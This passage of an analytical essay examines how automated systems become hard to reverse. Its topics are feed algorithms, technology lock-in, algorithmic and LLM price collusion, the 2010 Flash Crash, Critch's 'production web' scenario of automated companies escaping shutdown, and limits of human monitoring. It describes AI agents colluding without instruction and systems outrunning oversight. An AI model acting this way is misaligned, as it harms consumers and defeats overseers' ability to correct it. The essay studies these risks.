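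The algorithm may have changed users' attitudes without having a political aim. The posts it selected had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of selecting for engagement. If so, nobody chose this lasting change, although the experiment cannot show whether the algorithm was steering users in the sense of benefiting from the change.

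The evidence for hysteresis has one large gap, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The people who started with it off had earlier rejected the default. On average they were slightly older and better educated than the others, and more of them used X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control. People who deliberately choose a feed might also react more strongly to losing it.

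The attitudes are also self-reported, the effects are small, and Republicans and independents seem to account for most of them. The data come from one platform in one summer. Celia Díaz Catalán, another expert whom Science Media Centre Spain consulted, points out that the effect might grow or fade over time. Seven weeks is enough to show that attitudes don't revert immediately, but it provides little evidence of what people would think after two years without the algorithm.

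### The Meta study, and replacing a feed instead of removing it

An earlier and better-known experiment measured only what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a reverse-chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

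An experiment that only removes a system cannot show whether the system never changed anybody or made changes that lasted. People who left X's algorithm gave the same result as those in the Meta study, even though joining X's algorithm did have an effect. This weakens the case that Meta's algorithms had little effect on attitudes, but it doesn't establish that they had a lasting one, since nobody has measured what joining them would have done to people who had avoided them.

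The comparison feed also changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to reduce the spread of voter fraud claims. Using other data from the company, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources dropped by about 24 per cent. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and the emergency changes may explain a good part of that difference. This criticism mainly affects the findings about what people saw, but it also means that participants who left the algorithm left an unusually cautious version of it.

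Replacing a feed's ranking algorithm may improve attitudes more than switching it off. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months from September 2024, a browser extension changed what some participants saw, for example by showing them more posts likely to appeal to both parties or more news from reliable sources. Across the five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of widening.

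This improvement is small, and Stray and colleagues found none in well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. They expect the effect would be larger if a platform used such a ranking for everyone, because people would also adapt what they post. The study did not first make participants more polarised, so it does not show that a better ranking can undo the effects of a worse one. But it is evidence that attitudes formed on these platforms can change. A platform that relied on this remedy would still be running an environment optimiser, and its users would depend on whoever chose the ranking.

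### How leaving becomes expensive

An organisation that depends on an AI system may be unable to undo its effects, even if the surroundings would recover once it was switched off. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe an organisation that still has the legal authority and physical access to stop an automated system, but has no workable way to operate without it. This can happen because people have lost the skills to do the work themselves, because contracts and equipment tie the organisation to the system, or because other organisations have arranged their own work around it.

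Economists call a related problem lock-in. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive and drivers may choose either side of the road. At first the choices are haphazard. Once one side gets far enough ahead, it is safer for everyone to join it, and soon all traffic keeps to that side. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road, might have decided which side won. Offering individual drivers a small reward to change sides would then be useless. A coordinated change can work, as when Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on a single day in 1967.

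Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, applied the same reasoning to technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical version in *Path dependence*. People arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B. At the start, half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each time someone adopts a technology, it becomes worth 0.1 more to everyone who chooses it later.

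If *n*_A people have adopted A and *n*_B have adopted B, a person with a taste for B will nevertheless choose A when

8 + 0.1*n*_A > 10 + 0.1*n*_B,

which means when A is more than 20 adoptions ahead. The lead wanders at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a long series of coin tosses, so sooner or later it passes 20 in one direction. From then on everyone makes the same choice. When A is 30 ahead, a subsidy of more than 1 would be needed to win back the people who prefer B. When A is 100 ahead, the figure is 8. A subsidy that would have tipped the market early on has no effect later.

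The market can also settle on the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3. The first person sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone after them. By the time 90 people have adopted A, it is worth 19. B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it, but anyone who now switches to B alone gets 4.

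The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can foresee such traps. The supplier of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money once B had become the better product. If no supplier or buyer finds a remedy worth its cost, they argued, staying with A is the most efficient choice available. They also disputed the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies that found an advantage of at most 2 to 6 per cent for the rival Dvorak layout. Puffert replies that the interesting cases are those in which people could not foresee which technology would turn out better. That situation seems more relevant to systems that change their surroundings, because some of what a buyer needs to know does not exist until the system has been running for some time.

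David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in 1980. A society can change a technology most easily when it is new, but nobody knows yet what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is tied to so many other things that changing it is slow and expensive.

Some invented figures show how the two halves of the dilemma combine. Suppose leaving the traffic software would cost the council 10 units in the first year, and this cost grows by 20 per cent a year as more equipment and organisations come to rely on the software. After *t* years the cost is 10 × 1.2^*t*, or about 25 after five years and 62 after ten. The council should leave only if staying would do more harm than leaving would cost. After ten years, the harm needed to justify leaving is therefore about six times what it was at the start, even if the software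 has not changed.

Suppose that staying would do 30 units of further harm whenever the council decides. Leaving is then worthwhile for the first six years. If the evidence of harm takes eight years to collect, leaving will cost 43 units by then, and a council that weighs the figures correctly will keep the software. If the council had kept enough staff and spare equipment to hold the growth in cost to 5 per cent, leaving after eight years would have cost about 15 units, and the council would have left. Those precautions would have been worth up to 15 units to a council that knew the harm was coming, and about 3 to one that thought there was a one-in-five chance of it.

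Real costs need not rise so steadily. They may fall when a contract ends, when equipment wears out, or when a competitor offers to handle the transfer. But equipment rarely wears out all at once. Puffert describes how more than half the world's railway routes came to use a track width that the engineer George Stephenson adopted from horse-drawn coal carts. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but the width has survived because new track had to fit the existing wheels and new wheels had to fit the existing track. City software that has to work with sensors, signals and navigation apps of different ages could persist in the same way.

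The calculation also treats the council's costs and the residents' harm as if the same people bore both. If the council pays to drop the software while residents suffer from its use, the council may keep it long after the city as a whole would gain from dropping it. Puffert makes a similar point about Liebowitz and Margolis, whose categories cover total efficiency but not who gains and who loses.

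Meta's emergency measures are a documented case of an organisation withdrawing its own automated changes. Bagchi and colleagues found that news from trustworthy sources became more prominent from 3 November 2020 until 8 March 2021, after which the company returned to its ordinary ranking. The withdrawal was easy because Meta controlled the whole system, needed no other organisation's agreement and had used the measures for only a few months. It also had a commercial reason to end them. Some employees, whose accounts Bagchi and colleagues cite, said Meta dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth.

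In the Meta experiment, people without the ordinary ranking algorithm spent much less time on the platforms. A company that sells advertising would lose revenue if all its users did the same. Stray and colleagues' results suggest that this loss depends on what replaces the algorithm. Their alternative rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 on X.

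### When a loss is permanent

A change can be hard to reverse and last for years without being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki propose that humanity as a whole has permanently lost its influence over the future only if people no longer have meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Neither dependence on a system nor a temporary loss of control meets that test.

The test separates how much influence people have at a given moment from whether they could get it back, which depends on what is still available to them, such as knowledge, equipment, legal authority and the ability to organise. Two cities might have equally little say over their traffic today, but a city with a rival supplier and a few engineers who remember the old system would be better placed to regain control than a city with neither. A city could also regain control by replacing its software with a different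 system it could direct, even if the old streets and habits never returned.

Waiting to see whether people recover cannot show that a loss of control is permanent. If a city has not regained control after ten years, Sienicki and Sienicki say that researchers should report only that it did not recover within ten years. To call the loss permanent, researchers would have to explain why each realistic route back is closed and will stay closed. The X experiment is far from showing this. Its participants could unfollow an account in seconds, and most of them probably saw no reason to.

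The test's weak point is the word "realistic". In the invented example, leaving the software after 30 years would cost nearly 2,400 units. If the council's entire budget were 1,000, it could not pay, but a national government might be able to, and a new supplier might bring the price down. The loss would then be permanent for the council acting alone but reversible for the country. It would become permanent for the country only if nobody could any longer pay for, build or order a replacement.

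## What happens when many automated systems act on one another

A city's traffic software operates alongside other automated systems, such as delivery fleets, navigation apps and car parks with automated pricing. These systems respond to one another, so a council could understand its own software perfectly and still not foresee how they will all behave together. Economists have studied this problem most closely in pricing, where programs with separate owners can keep prices high without being instructed to.

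### How software learns to punish a price cut

Suppose two car parks across the street from each other each charge either a high or a low price every week. Each earns 10 if both charge the high price and 6 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it takes most of the drivers and earns 13, while the other earns 3. A car park earns more this week by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, so two owners who cared only about this week would both charge the low price.

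Now suppose each car park charges the high price if the two prices were the same last week, and the low price if they differed. The table shows what happens if car park A breaks this rule once.

| Week | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | High | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Low | High | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | High | High | 10 | 10 |

The price cut raises A's profit by 3 in the first week and lowers it by 4 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if A values next week's profit at less than three-quarters of this week's. Economists call B's response a punishment, but it is also B's best option. Under the rule, A charges the low price in week 2, so B would earn 6 by matching it and 3 by keeping its own price high.

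Nobody has to write such a rule. Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Krueger and colleagues tested, can arrive at something similar. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, here last week's two prices, and a column for each price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After each week, the program updates one cell:

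new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (this week's profit + δ × the best Q in next week's situation)

The learning rate, α, is the weight given to new experience, and δ is how much a unit of next week's profit is worth today. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. If it cuts its price, it earns 13 that week, but by the next week its rival has also cut. The best Q in that situation is lower, which pulls down the estimate for cutting. Once that estimate falls below the one for keeping the price high, the program cuts only when it experiments. The program can learn this without any concept of a rival or an agreement, because the other car park's price is one more feature of the situation.

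Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market with 15 possible prices, running 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. The programs' profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single period. The other then cut its own price, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In one example, where the starting price was 1.78, the second program cut its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the first cut. Cutting the price reduced a program's profits in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 or 4 per cent.

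High prices alone would have been weaker evidence of collusion, because a program that learns badly may also charge too much. Waltman and Kaymak had earlier simulated programs with no memory, which cannot punish rivals, and found high prices even among them. In Calvano and colleagues' market, most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to the future. With three or four firms, the programs still colluded substantially, though less than with two.

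The main objection is that the programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. A firm that changed its price every hour would need about 23 years to complete 200,000 periods. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few businesses would accept decades of experiments, and competitors could exploit a program while it was still learning.

### Petrol stations with one adopter or several

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real market, German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, and Germany's price-disclosure rules let anyone see what every station charges. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from pricing behaviour. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the team tracked how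 often each station changed its price and how quickly it responded to competitors, crude oil prices and the local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from the others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that head offices help pay for new technology. Adoption raised margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, by roughly 15 per cent on average. Stations with no local competitor gained little or nothing, which suggests that the software raised margins partly by reducing competition, not just by predicting demand better.

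In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The increase was almost 40 per cent compared with areas where none had. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated it at 28 per cent for pairs of stations, so the size depends on the method. Where every station had adopted, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The punishment in the simulations had the same pattern.

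The study cannot show whether the programs learned this separately. Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. If rivals use the same program, their high margins may come from its design or from data that it pools, in which case one company could change the result. Plaintiffs in the United States make a similar claim about RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the German stations or their suppliers. They add that economic theory is divided, since some combinations of algorithms make competition fiercer.

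Regulators can change how such a market behaves, though not always as they intended. After new German fuel-price rules took effect, stations went from seven or eight price jumps a day to a single rise around midday. A study by ZEW Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Drivers could more easily tell when fuel was cheap, but margins rose, especially on petrol. Two weeks is too short to show where prices will settle.

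### Language models that set prices

A shop that uses a large language model can skip the decades of training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 models into a market almost identical to Calvano and colleagues'. Each model received up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer. The models could affect each other only through their prices.

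Within 300 periods, the models were charging more than competing firms would. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One repeated that the model should protect profitability, and the other pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The first version led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily choose between these wordings without realising that the choice affected competition.

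The evidence for punishment is weaker here than in the Q-learning simulations. Under the first version, when one model lowered its price by a dollar, the other's next price was about 10 cents lower on average. By the same estimates, a permanent one-dollar cut would eventually lower the other's price by only about 20 cents, which might not be enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

Fish and colleagues also restarted the runs from an early period and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. What the models wrote therefore affected what they charged, although the researchers had also erased some of their other notes. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars, so a stated fear of price wars can explain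 only part of the result.

Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study in which Adams and colleagues found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. Collusion could explain the faster increase, but so could software that had become better at finding customers who would pay more. The petrol study remains the strongest evidence from outside the laboratory, and it concerns older software.

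Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. Clark and Ershov say that in most jurisdictions, a firm that independently adopts pricing software does not break competition law, even if high prices follow. However, Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

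The owners have lost very little control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because they wanted profit and are getting it. The people with less control are their customers, who relied on competition to keep prices down, and the regulators who are supposed to protect that competition. Because the owners gain, they have little reason to look into what their software is doing.

### The Flash Crash, second by second

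In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, by contrast, many of the firms whose programs were trading wanted to leave the market. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, later reconstructed the afternoon's events in a report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

The fall began in the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 pm, bad news about European debt had unsettled the market, and the value of orders waiting to buy E-Minis had dropped by 55 per cent since early morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale,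 the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in very large numbers but hold few contracts for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

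With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, those trades alone would add about 2,400 contracts to the next minute's sales. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds, and orders to buy dropped below 1 per cent of their morning level.

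This happened without any program needing to malfunction. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that the most active high-frequency traders behaved the same way as prices fell on 6 May as they had over the previous three days. The fund's program, in effect, treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. That works when the volume comes from new buyers, but much of it came from traders repeatedly reselling the same contracts.

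At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the pause worked without anyone repairing the program or switching it off.

The pause worked partly because it stopped everyone at once. For five seconds, no trades could drive further sales, and no firm lost business to a competitor by waiting. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause. Buyers also had a reason to return, because nothing had happened in the few minutes of falling prices to make America's largest companies worth 5 per cent less. The exchange had written the rule in advance, so no person had to decide in time to stop trading.

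In the market for individual shares, each firm stopped separately, and this made matters worse. Many trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and their operators then had to work out whether the data were wrong or some disaster had occurred. A significant number withdrew from the market completely. Each pause was sensible for the firm that made it, but together they removed the buyers that the market needed. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

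The Securities and Exchange Commission approved new rules for shares in the S&P 500 on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it would stop across the United States for five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news had moved the market. In that case, the lower price might be the right one, and there would be no reason to expect a pause to reverse the fall.

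A pause would not help drivers at the two car parks either, because both programs would start again with the same tables and the same high prices. When Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut in their experiment, the programs returned to high prices on their own.

### Processes that continue whichever agents take part

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that competition among automated companies could be just as hard to disturb. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to run their course whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be an easier way to keep one person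 away from the restaurant than persuading that person alone.

Critch's main illustration is a story about a "production web". Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and it works so well that it replaces most of the managers. Firms that do not automate fall behind. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, too quickly for banks and regulators to follow, and give up ordinary currency for digital money that leaves no useful records. People receive cheap goods and generous redundancy payments, so nobody can show a court that they have suffered harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to live.

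In other versions, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks keep up by automating themselves. The outcome is the same, because competition favours whichever firms produce faster. Critch concludes that correcting or closing one company would not be enough, since another would take its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments online as tkgilbert, says that the structure of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulation, explains such outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms does.

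Parts of the story resemble the 2010 crash. High-frequency traders traded rapidly with one another, like the machines in the story, and regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation. But the exchange stopped the fall by pausing trading, without needing that explanation, and the first new trading rules came well before it was published. Critch writes that it makes no difference how or when banks and governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do. The pause is a reason to doubt that they must fall behind, because people can also write rules that operate at machine speed.

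The petrol stations fit Critch's story less well. In the story, a firm that automates gains an advantage and forces its rivals to follow. But in areas with two or three stations, one that adopted pricing software alone did not raise its margin, though it may have gained customers or saved on staff, which margins do not show. Where all the stations adopted it, competition weakened, which would make it easier for a slower firm to survive. Critch also imagines that courts will find no harm because goods are cheap, whereas pricing software causes a harm recognised in competition law but may involve no agreement that can be punished under it.

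Nothing like the later steps has been observed in these markets. Petrol stations still need drivers, and the mutual fund was selling to protect an investment it already held. For companies to stop needing people altogether, shareholders and boards would have to let them keep running without benefiting any owner, and governments would have to allow it. Critch gives reasons why they might. In one version, countries with loose rules attract the automated firms, and stricter countries either follow or decline. Officials who want to stop the companies would have to fight a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Intervention could fail for these reasons, but the story assumes that it always does.

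The strength of the competitive pressure would depend on how much looking after people slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size and earn the same return on their capital. One reinvests 99 per cent of its profit, while the other reinvests 95 per cent because it spends more on people's needs. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold and is more than two-thirds as large. But if waiting for human approval also halves the second company's growth rate, it grows only about 83-fold in that time and ends up less than a hundredth of the first company's size.

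Generous owners could therefore survive for a very long time, but slow ones would soon become insignificant. Critch's automated companies succeed mainly because they negotiate and close deals faster, so his argument depends on human oversight being slow as well as expensive. A rule that slowed every company equally, as the trading pause did, would remove the disadvantage of slow oversight within the market it covered.

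Critch does not claim that these processes are always bad or impossible to change. He suggests reducing competitive pressure and designing ways for companies to cooperate more, as well as working on the goals of individual AI systems. He also supports a proposal for companies to compete at regulating AI, in the hope that this would produce protective rules as reliably as ordinary competition produces goods.

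### Replacing the agents in an experiment

If a process is agent-agnostic, replacing the agents should leave the outcome much the same. Fish and colleagues' experiments come close to testing this, because they used nearly the same market as Calvano and colleagues. Prices rose above the competitive level with both Q-learning programs and GPT-4. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report the same result with the much more capable GPT-5.2, and when the two firms used different pricing agents.

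The way the agents were set up still affected prices. One sentence in GPT-4's instructions changed how high prices went, and Q-learning programs without a memory competed almost normally. So an owner or regulator could lower prices by changing the software, but an owner would have little reason to, since the instructions that led to lower prices also led to lower profits.

Researchers have found similar behaviour in less restricted markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) set out to replicate a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms in the 2024 experiment had lasting memory but could not communicate directly, and they divided the market by each specialising in particular goods. In a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, which Fish and colleagues cite, language models colluded by communicating through means other than prices.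 Banning messages between firms might therefore reduce collusion, but the simpler pricing experiments suggest that some would remain.

Buyers may also hand their decisions to software. *Institutional AI* summarises a 2026 study in which Affonso describes an online market where people shop through AI agents. The platform learns how to present products, the sellers learn how to offer them, and both learn to exploit the shopping agents' biases. Their strategies reinforce each other and consumers lose, even though the platform and sellers never agree to cooperate. Competition between sellers does not protect buyers here, because all the sellers can learn to exploit the same biases.

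Agents that run on the same model may share its mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* argues that one unusual case or malicious instruction could mislead all of them at once. In the Flash Crash, prices of a cent and $100,000 made it obvious that something was wrong. Identical agents might instead all give the same wrong answer with high confidence, and an operator who asked several of them to check one another's work would see only that they agreed.

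## Whether people can notice, decide and act in time

To correct an automated system, people need a working control loop of their own that can keep pace with it. Chin and colleagues point out that measurements may lag behind events and that the people in charge may be unable to decide what to do, while the system continues to act.

### Noticing

Suppose a city's software makes 10,000 decisions an hour about signals, tolls and routes, and one in 1,000 is faulty. A reviewer picks 60 decisions an hour at random and recognises every fault among them. On average, the reviewer has to check 1,000 decisions to find one fault, which takes about 17 hours. By then the software has made about 170 faulty decisions. There is a one-in-20 chance that the reviewer will find no fault in the first 50 hours, during which the software will make about 500 faulty decisions.

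It is even harder to notice that faults have become more common. In a 40-hour week, the reviewer would see 2.4 faults on average, or 4.8 if the fault rate doubled. But even at the old rate, the reviewer would see five or more in about one week in ten, so a single week with that many is weak evidence that the rate has risen.

Targeted alarms change these figures a great deal. Suppose an alarm picks out 100 unusual decisions an hour, including eight of the hour's ten faults. A reviewer who checks 60 of those decisions an hour will find the first fault after about 12 minutes, when the software has made only two faults. A reviewer who checks only these decisions will never see the other two faults an hour, which do not trigger the alarm. If the reviewer instead makes ten of the 60 checks at random, finding one of these hidden faults will take 500 hours on average, and by then the software will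 have made 1,000 of them.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained that operators of industrial plants need alarms because they cannot watch uneventful displays attentively for long. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not reliably solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

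But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, which is hard because a working alarm is also silent when there is no fault. Bainbridge accepted that operators might need alarms on their alarms, but warned that too many flashing lights would confuse them. In the city example, 92 of the 100 alarms each hour are false. The council could test the alarm with known faults, but that would not show how it handles faults nobody has thought of.

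Automatic control can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If traffic on a road slowly grows, the software might keep journey times normal by giving that road a little more green-light time each week, until it can't add any more. The council would see steady journey times and then a sudden jam. Bainbridge advised monitoring unusual changes in the process as well as the result, and designing automatic systems to fail obviously.

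Checking decisions one by one does not help if none of them is faulty on its own. At the two-road junction, all twenty retimings followed the engineer's rule, so a reviewer checking each one against it would have approved them all. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to track journey times across many retimings and suspect that the retimings were the cause. This is usual with environment optimisers, where the harm may come from the accumulated change rather than any one decision.

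### Deciding

Someone who notices a possible fault must then judge whether the machine is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is incorrect. Allan Tucker, an AI researcher at Brunel University of London, says in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, that this can be a reasonable way to avoid blame. A doctor who overrules an AI system and is mistaken must defend that choice, so agreeing with the system may feel safer.

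The ironies in Bainbridge's title concern how automation affects operators over a longer period. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include taking over in an emergency. Emergencies call for more skill than ordinary running, but skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be able to take over well. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on what they learned by running it by hand, but their successors never had that experience.

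Operators who take over suddenly also don't know enough about what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. In that time, the city's software would make another 2,500 to 5,000 decisions.

Even a fully skilled and up-to-date operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because the owner installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable overall. If the owner automated the process because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a doubtful standard. Designers could make the computer work by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, but Bainbridge acknowledged that this might be less efficient. Under the competition that Critch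 describes, a company might not be able to accept the delay.

### Doctors on days without AI

Medicine offers a way to measure whether working with AI weakens the judgement people need to work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

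Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. As part of a separate trial, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations in the three months before the software arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

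The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience.

On days when the software was on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. A manager who compared days with and without the software would conclude that AI was helping, although the doctors had found more on their own before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in the same way, if the doctors in those trials had also become worse at working without it.

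The study has serious weaknesses, many of which its authors list. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI whom Science Media Centre also consulted, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He doubts that such experienced doctors would lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits.

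The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating every such decline as harmful. They distinguish automation bias from skill reallocation, in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to something else. They consider reallocation unsafe only if an institution does not preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

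*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills in this way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues looked for the effect in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (June 2026), and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whereas the Polish figures include adenomas of any size, so the rates are not directly comparable.

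| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more while they had AI. By the last stage, their improvement since the start almost disappears once the comparison allows for differences between the doctors. The unadjusted figure is higher, but the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start carried out few examinations in that stage. The experienced doctors' rates did not change significantly at any stage.

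Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Or perhaps the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on software that was not helping them. If the loss is temporary, a hospital that abandons AI has less to worry about than one whose AI fails unexpectedly, where doctors would have to take over while still used to having help, as the Polish doctors were.

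### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

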